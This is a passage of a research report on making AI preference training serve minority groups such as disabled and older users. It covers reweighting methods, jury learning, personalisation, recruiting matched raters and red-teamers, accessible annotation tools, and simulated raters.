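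The same researchers also used real opinions, from surveys in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular answer to a question as the winner and another answer as the loser, then trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The group-robust method improved the results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. It gave more weight to the second and fifth groups, which were Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in the paper. Japan had the most data of all. But these survey data are much tidier than the choices of individual raters, because using only the most popular answer leaves out all the disagreement within each country.

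Training a separate reward model for each group works less well when the group is small, because the model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 5% group supplies 500, so its reward model may have more than four times the error of a model trained on all 10,000. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, recreated the film-review experiment with different minority shares and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only when its share reached about 20%.

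SharedRep-RLHF addresses this by training a shared layer of the reward model on all the groups' comparisons. The layer picks out a small number of traits the groups have in common, such as conciseness or correctness, so each group needs only its own weights on those traits. For example, data from sighted raters can help the model recognise a correct answer, and a few blind raters can show how much correctness matters to them compared with layout.

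Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the film task, both groups valued short reviews, and the minority also wanted positive ones. In mathematics, both valued correct answers, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. When a chatbot was trained with the true preferences, the minority's average scores were 0.81 on films and 0.42 on mathematics.

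| Minority share | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better than sharing once the minority reached 15%, probably because the group then had enough data of its own and the shared layer had become a constraint. The 20% figure is therefore not a general threshold, and MaxMin's mathematics scores don't rise steadily with the minority's share.

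The shared layer may also miss the need that sets a group apart, because it learns mainly from the majority's choices. If sighted raters never reject an answer because its table is unreadable to blind people, the model can learn about this trait only from the few comparisons made by blind raters. In both tasks the groups had something in common, and neither task tested a need found only in the minority.

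### Modelling each rater

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that keeps every rater separate. It was developed for detecting toxic comments, where a majority vote can override the people a comment targets. A program learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The program repeatedly draws juries of raters who fit that description, predicts their verdicts, and reports the result of the median jury.

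This method requires a developer to state whose judgement counts. In the timetable example, the average 12-person jury would need five blind members to choose sentences, because four would produce a tie. The software can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision, so a developer could find this number without doing the algebra. It can also vary the jury by topic, so blind jurors could have more seats for questions about layout than for questions about poetry.

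Gordon and colleagues found that information about raters' groups improved predictions of their toxicity ratings somewhat, but information about the individual rater helped much more. They used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. On a scale from 0 to 4, the program's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average. The average error was 0.81 for a version given only the raters' groups, and 0.90 for a conventional model that made one prediction for everybody.

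The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the designs of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset would imply, and they changed 14% of the decisions. Whether the new decisions were better depends on whether one accepts the moderators' view of who should judge.

Personalised reward models go further by scoring answers separately for each user. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one way to build them. The algorithm learns a small set of scoring functions from everyone's comparisons, along with a set of weights for each rater. One function might reward a tidy appearance and another ease of listening. A sighted rater might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a blind rater the reverse. The proposal then applies "democratic filtering" to the personalised models and uses them as a jury, so they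 can also guide a single chatbot for everyone.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for adapting the chatbot to each user. Personalisation could serve people with unusual preferences without making answers worse for anyone else. A system can store a compact description of each user, adjust a small part of the model, or put the user's past requests and stated preferences into the prompt. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on a benchmark of personalised tasks.

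The methods need different information, both in training and in use:

| Method | Needed in training | Needed when someone uses the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Population weighting | Each rater's group and its share of the population | Nothing |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Each rater's group, or enough choices to infer one | Nothing |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Each rater's group | The user's group, as a label in the prompt |
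| SharedRep-RLHF | Each rater's group, or enough choices to infer one | Nothing |
| Jury learning | Each rater's identity and any trait used to pick jurors | A jury chosen by the developer |
| Personalised reward models | Each rater's identity and choices | The user's own choices, history or stated preferences |

Personalisation is difficult for new users because the system has no history to learn from and has to start from a default. A blind person whose first answer is an unreadable table may leave before giving any feedback. Asking users at the start which layout they need would help more than waiting for the system to infer it.

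Gârbacea would personalise style and format but keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everybody. Disability makes the two harder to separate. If a medicine's dose appears only in a table that a screen reader garbles, the format affects safety. A chatbot also has to choose which facts to present to someone with kidney disease, even though the facts themselves stay the same.

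### Group labels, privacy and the worst-off

Any method that relies on a label such as "blind" risks treating the people who share it as interchangeable. Blind users disagree about length and detail, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that raters' demographic details predicted their individual judgements poorly. Supporters of jury learning can reply that it predicts each person's judgements separately and uses labels only to choose the jury. Sorting raters by their choices avoids labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes grouping people by demographic traits and by inferred patterns of preference.

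But sorting raters by their choices may overlook a small group. If the algorithm looks for two groups, it will probably find the biggest division in the pool, which might be between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. The blind raters would then be split between the two, and the other raters would outvote them again in each reward model. Looking for more groups could solve this, but each group would have less data.

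Another objection to inferring groups from choices is that it may not protect raters' privacy, even though it removes the need to ask them about disability. Gârbacea notes that a system can infer health conditions from apparently harmless preferences. For example, a cluster of people who never choose tables is close to a list of screen-reader users. Even a stored request for "no tables" reveals something about the person who made it, so people should be able to see and delete it, as Gârbacea proposes for all learned preferences.

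Critics can also object that the worst-off group may dominate. If 1% of users score one style of answer at 0.30 and another at 0.31, while everyone else scores the first at 0.90 and the second at 0.40, a strict worst-group rule picks the second style. The small group gains 0.01 and the other 99% lose 0.50. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their objective can be too cautious and can lower average performance. They offer a setting that balances the worst group against the average, but choosing the right balance is a moral question that experiments can't settle.

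It can be hard to tell which group is worst off. Adding ten to every score from one group's reward model would not change its predictions of which answers the group prefers, but that group would almost certainly no longer have the lowest average. Before using MaxMin-RLHF, a developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide which group gets help.

Measuring prediction errors, as the group-robust method does, avoids this problem but can give too much weight to a group whose members disagree. If they are evenly split on every question, the group will always have a high error, because no model can predict their choices. Its weight may keep growing even though no answer would satisfy the group better. Blind raters who all reject the same table are easier to predict, so the algorithm might give them less weight once it has learned their preference. A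 developer could reduce this risk by comparing each group's error with the lowest error possible, given how much its members disagree.

### Tests with disabled and older people

None of the experiments with MaxMin-RLHF, Group Robust Preference Optimization or SharedRep-RLHF involved disabled or older raters as a group. Most of the groups' preferences came from rules written by researchers or characters played by GPT-4. Invented groups are useful for checking an algorithm because researchers know their true preferences. But their members are far more consistent than real people and don't belong to several groups at once.

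Jury learning used real raters, and Gordon and colleagues mention age and disability status when they introduce their toxicity dataset. Their fuller description of the data lists age but not disability, and they report group results only for race, gender and politics. All 18 moderators who designed juries were under 35, and the form they used did not let them reserve a seat for an older or disabled juror.

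The closest work on disability trains a specialised system instead of protecting a minority in a mixed pool. Kim and colleagues took their criteria from blind and low-vision people. *German4All* (2025) cites a study by Gao, Johnson and colleagues that tested whether preference training could personalise simplified German for people with intellectual disabilities. A tool built only for such users has no majority with other needs to outvote them.

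Commercial chatbots do have that majority. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote in June 2026 that developers had not yet applied these methods to widely available models. They added that a single model can reflect only a limited number of preferences, however its developer combines the ratings.

A first test of reweighting for disability could be fairly simple. Researchers could collect everyday comparisons from a pool in which 10% of raters use screen readers, then train one reward model in the ordinary way, one with extra weight on those raters, and one with a shared layer and separate weights for each group. They could then train a chatbot with each reward model and ask screen-reader users who supplied none of the training data to complete tasks with its answers. Sighted users should do the same tasks, because the case for a method that helps blind users depends heavily on whether it makes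 answers worse for everyone else.

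## Trials of recruiting and involving the people concerned

Reweighting cannot add judgements that nobody collected, so several research teams have changed whom they recruit, which answers they offer or who writes the instructions. Their results suggest that members of a group notice some harms that outsiders miss. But no published trial appears to have recruited disabled, older or chronically ill people for everyday preference comparisons and then measured whether the chatbot served them better.

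### Matching raters to the group under attack

Google DeepMind's STAR project tested whether it matters who judges an attack on a particular group. Its software gave each red-teamer a rule to make the chatbot break. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the software also named a target group defined by race, gender or both, such as Black women. It then sent the conversation to two raters who had identified themselves as members of that group. Each rated, on a four-point scale, whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained why. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third member of the group read the conversation and both explanations and added another rating, and Google kept all three ratings.

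For comparison, Weidinger and colleagues sent some conversations to people outside the targeted group. Members alone rated 59% of the conversations, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both groups rated 17%. The table gives the share of ratings in which the rater said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
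| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

An appendix to the paper gives the outsiders' rate for hate speech as 40%. With either figure, members flagged hate speech noticeably more often than outsiders did, while the difference for stereotypes could easily be due to chance. The p-values somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because the two groups mostly rated different conversations and each person rated many.

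Raters who flag more remarks aren't necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the best claim to judge it, and the raters' written reasons give this some support. Members objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to blame the chatbot for failing to challenge a user's remark, and to excuse it if it added a disclaimer. The groups seem to have been looking for different things, so making outsiders stricter would not have reproduced the members' judgements. Disabled raters might add most when judging flattering remarks, since GPT-4 largely missed the insult in telling someone that autism is a gift.

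Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts targeting their own group, compared with 29% for outsiders, and the difference was not significant. But the instructions told everyone which group to target, so the experiment couldn't show whether a disabled red-teamer would think of a danger the instructions didn't mention.

STAR matched raters only by race and gender, but it could have included disability without giving red-teamers more complicated instructions. After each conversation, they already recorded which groups it had mentioned, with disability and age among the options. Google could have sent conversations about disability to its many disabled participants, but its three participants over 65 would have had to judge all the conversations about old age. Google also fell short of its recruitment targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, so matching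 by less common disabilities would probably require a dedicated search for raters.

### Letting people who stutter write the instructions

Matched raters still apply rules that somebody else wrote. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, describe a project in which people who stutter helped write the rules for labelling recordings of stuttered speech. Developers use such recordings to train speech recognition. The project did not involve rating chatbot answers.

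The project began with doubts about Sep-28k, a collection of more than 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts. Two researchers who stutter had relabelled 2,621 of the clips. They favoured clips on which the original annotators agreed unanimously, whose labels a developer who used agreement as a test of quality would have trusted, and still changed the labels on over a quarter. The original annotators had mostly marked too much stuttering. In 288 clips they had marked a stretched sound where the two researchers heard none, while in 35 clips they had missed one that the researchers heard. Some had counted an ordinary, thoughtful "um" as a stutter.

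Eight people took part in the new project. Seven of them stutter, as does Wu, its senior researcher. Two participants who work with AI criticised the existing labels, then tested a draft of the guidelines on real recordings. Two speech-language pathologists, one of whom stutters, tested the next version. Finally, four people who had contributed recordings reviewed the labels on their own speech.

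The participants' experience of stuttering changed how they interpreted sounds. In one recording, a speaker seemed to repeat "how" and stretch its first letter. Charan Sridhar, a participant, heard a block, in which a person tries to speak and cannot. He compared a block to bumping repeatedly against a jammed door, and stretching a sound to slowly pushing a heavy one. The revised guidelines warn annotators that what they hear may differ from what the speaker is experiencing. They also suggest listening for breathing, checking for quiet blocks that software has cut out, and allowing for several kinds of stutter in one word.

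Participants sometimes disagreed. In one recording, Sridhar heard a slight block that Wu could not hear, and one pathologist doubted that breathing was a reliable sign. The guidelines therefore present such signs as things to consider. Wu also proposed replacing the usual majority vote with a process in which one person labels a recording and others with relevant experience check it in turn.

Tang and colleagues did not measure any effect on speech recognition. The four speakers liked the labels, and one called them a big improvement on earlier datasets, but they also found stutters that the annotators had missed. Researchers could test whether the new guidelines help by training the same speech recogniser on the old and new labels and comparing its mistakes on new speakers. The relabelling shows that experience of stuttering can change the data a great deal, but nobody has yet shown how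 much this improves speech recognition.

### Varied raters need varied answers

The two datasets with the most deliberate recruitment, PRISM and Community Alignment, were designed to include people of varied nationalities and backgrounds. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues ran separate studies in 33 countries on Prolific, with quotas to stop the largest workforces dominating. The census-matched samples from Britain and the United States needed at least 300 people each. The full pool still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English. Community Alignment includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five of its countries.

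PRISM also offers some evidence that who is recruited affects which model is chosen. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels from the US sample, let each panel choose its favourite of 21 language models, and measured how well the choice suited other people. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the population better on average but suited people who weren't white less well. The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment with panels of disabled people, because PRISM does not record disability.

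Recruiting different people achieves little if the answers they choose between are all alike. A blind rater can't choose an answer written in sentences if all four answers are tables. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper behind Community Alignment, documents this problem for moral and cultural values. In a survey of 15,000 people, participants within each country differed widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values, but the 21 language models tested leaned heavily towards secular ones. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average.

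To address this, the researchers gave one model a short instruction to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the figure to 60%. They call the method negatively correlated sampling because once one answer takes an approach, the others are less likely to repeat it. For the opening prompt of each conversation in Community Alignment, raters saw three answers written this way and one ordinary answer from Meta's Llama.

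To test the effect on training, the researchers paired PRISM's prompts with three sets of answers: independent answers from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers from one model. GPT-4o then picked the answer closest to a chosen value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets hardly moved towards that value and beat their original versions only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on the varied answers won around 70% to 90% of the time. The prompts and judge stayed the same, so the difference came from the answers. However, GPT-4o did both the rating and the final judging, so the experiment shows what models can learn from varied answers, not how human raters respond to them.

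Answers that differ in values would not necessarily help a disabled rater. Four answers about grief might differ in religious outlook but all be too long for someone with severe fatigue. A developer interested in disability would have to ask for differences in layout, length, pace and assumptions about what the user can see or do. If usable layouts were as rare as traditional answers, a rater who made 67 comparisons would see a usable layout about ten times, compared with 40 times at the higher rate.

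PRISM reduced differences in answer length by telling models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings and participants wouldn't tire. The models often exceeded the limit, averaging 89 words, but the data still can't show much about who needs a long explanation. Community Alignment let raters explain their choices, which they did in 44% of comparisons. This is a useful safeguard because someone who found all four answers unusable could say so.

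### Consulting communities about the rules

People can say more in a discussion than by choosing between fixed answers. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reports on eight online focus groups with 44 Americans from four communities: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. None of the groups was defined by disability or age, though the participants' ages varied. Participants read chatbot conversations, rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them with a moderator for 90 minutes, and suggested better ones.

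Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules. Outside experts then checked that the wording reflected what participants had said. The table compares them with the sets of rules that developers had published for Claude, Llama 2 and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. It shows the share of each set that fell into four of the ten categories.

| Type of rule | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
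|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Being helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Being impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Being considerate | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |

These percentages count rules, so they don't show how much anyone cared about each one. The researchers also chose conversations about sensitive or hostile remarks, which must have influenced what participants discussed. They did not train a chatbot on the rules, so nobody knows whether the participants would have preferred the result.

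Under one rule, a chatbot should not assume anything about users' identity, preferences or intentions unless they state it. This would protect an older user from being treated as confused. It would do less for autistic users who are advised to avoid parties after mentioning their autism, because they have stated their identity. A focus group of autistic people might have noticed this problem.

Consultation could be especially useful to small groups because a rule doesn't have to win a majority of comparisons. Developers do not seem to have announced such a programme for disabled, older or chronically ill people in 2025 or 2026. The recent projects, such as the stuttering guidelines and Kim and colleagues' work on descriptions of street scenes, are small and specialised.

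### Making rating work accessible

Recruitment fails if people can't use the rating site. PRISM's participants scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the number hidden so it wouldn't influence them. A blind rater would need the screen reader to announce the slider's position. For people who can't use a slider, a site could also accept a typed number or a simple choice between two answers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring takes more thought than ranking, so choosing between two answers might also help people who tire quickly, though it wouldn't record how strongly they feel.

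The best evidence for screen-reader support still comes from the Chinese annotation team whose blind members outperformed many competitors after their client adapted its software. But a tool that suits people with one disability can exclude people who also have another. Under the stuttering guidelines, for example, annotators examine a picture of the sound wave, so a blind annotator who stutters would need an alternative.

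Google's STAR project tried flexible time on a larger scale. It paid participants for their time, at or above the local living wage, so that they had no reason to rush, and built rest and opt-out steps into the task. Participants spent 3,236 hours producing and judging 8,360 conversations, or about 23 minutes per conversation. Google did not compare paying for time with paying per task, so it is unclear how many slower workers stayed because of it. In the stuttering project, Tang and colleagues allowed extra time in meetings, confirmed whose turn it was to speak, and let people reply by chat or gesture.

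There is less direct evidence for paying people to take qualifying tests, and no trial seems to have measured whether payment changes who applies or passes. What the test measures also matters, because a reviewer who reads a rater's written explanation can accept an unusual choice that a test of agreement would count as a mistake. Community Alignment trained its raters, checked their attention and had people review their written explanations.

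Developers should test simpler forms with the people who will use them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, cites research in which experts overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities understood simplified text. It also reports that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable. A form that fits a small screen and shows one question at a time might help both groups.

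Some people will need a supporter to read answers aloud, operate the computer or explain a word. The supporter may hint at which answer is better, so that the dataset records the supporter's preference instead of the rater's. No published study seems to compare ratings made with and without a supporter. Tang and colleagues' meetings offer a partial model. When annotations conflicted, people who stutter always spoke first, and the others asked questions that helped them describe sensations. A rater could likewise choose before the supporter comments. Raters could also repeat a few comparisons with a different supporter to check whether their choices change.

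### Language models in place of disabled raters

Instead of recruiting disabled and older raters, a developer might tell a language model to choose answers as a blind person or an 80-year-old would. The Community Alignment experiments give this idea some support. A single instruction was enough to produce answers reflecting values that rarely appeared by default, so models may also contain more information about disabled people's needs than their usual answers show. They could help write varied answers for real raters to compare, or flag obvious faults such as "click the green button".

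The evidence on using models in place of human raters is mostly indirect and discouraging. Naming a group in the prompt made most of the reward models in Yang's study match that group's opinions less well, and telling chatbots that a user was autistic brought out stereotypes. Munir and colleagues ran no test of their own but conclude from earlier research that simulated perspectives often replace people's own with "caricatures of diversity". No published study appears to have compared simulated blind or older raters with real ones on everyday answers.

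Such a comparison would be the minimum before using simulated ratings in training. Community Alignment checked GPT-4o against 120 hand-labelled comparisons before relying on it to recognise values. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time for secular and traditional values, and 78% for the other pair. A simulated blind rater would have to pass a harder test, because the right answer is whatever blind people choose. The people in the test should also have had no part in writing the simulation's instructions.

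A model that simulates blind raters has to reproduce their disagreements as well as their average opinion. If half of blind raters want a brief description and half want a detailed one, a model that always picks the brief one agrees with half of them and hides the disagreement, however many times a developer asks it. Only real blind raters can reveal this error, so a developer has to recruit some of them before it can know whether the simulation is any good. Simulated ratings might then extend a small dataset of real ones.

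### Objections to recruiting by identity

Asking people to help because a product serves them badly can burden them further. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) warns that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. More than 2,000 volunteers tested chatbots at a hacking conference in 2023, and companies have sometimes rewarded outside experts with prestige or free access instead of money. Companies may also rely on employees from minorities to make their testing more diverse.

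Red-teaming can also do psychological harm. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of a tester who poses as someone with a history of eating disorders and asks for dieting advice. A person with that history might spot a dangerous answer sooner, but could also be hurt by it. Warnings, breaks and the right to refuse a topic help only if testers aren't penalised for refusing. If nobody calls the therapist on duty, organisers still can't assume that nobody was distressed.

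Paying participants answers part of this objection. STELA's participants received $75 an hour, and Community Alignment's received at least $28. Developers can also ask less of participants. Choosing the easier of two sets of instructions, for example, does not require anyone to relive discrimination or describe an illness. Repeated requests are harder to avoid, because a small group will get many if every company runs its own study. Companies would reduce the number by sharing datasets and rules.

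The charge of tokenism is harder to answer. Kirk and colleagues call participation in projects like theirs "thin" because they could not give participants power over deployed models and raters rarely share in the profits. The stuttering project went further and gave two participants continuing responsibility for reviewing and correcting the labels. A chatbot developer could similarly let disabled raters revise the guidelines, and publish its reasons when it rejects their advice. Even then, Tang and colleagues warn that people used to inaccessible products may expect too little. A blind rater might call an answer good because it is better than usual, so a developer should also check whether she can complete the task with it.

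Because labels such as "disabled" are broad, Munir and colleagues would match people to tasks by experience instead. For a question about layout, "uses a screen reader every day" is a better criterion than "blind", because some blind people use braille and some sighted people use screen readers. People also don't have to disclose a diagnosis, although their answer may still reveal a disability.

PRISM replaced names with code numbers, but Kirk and colleagues accept that personal conversations might still identify someone. The risk is greater for a rater with a rare condition. Restricting access to the data and letting raters withdraw would reduce this risk. But some people may prefer recognition to anonymity. Everyone in the stuttering project, for example, agreed to the use of their real names.

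Payments to participants need not be large. STELA paid its 44 participants $150 each, a total of $6,600. PRISM paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £16,000 in all, a tiny fraction of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day. Adapting software and finding people would probably cost more. If 2% of workers on a platform have difficulty seeing, as on Mechanical Turk in 2020, a developer would have to screen about 1,000 to find 20. Recruiting through disabled people's organisations would probably be quicker, but it would favour people who are active in them, so a developer would still need some raters from elsewhere.
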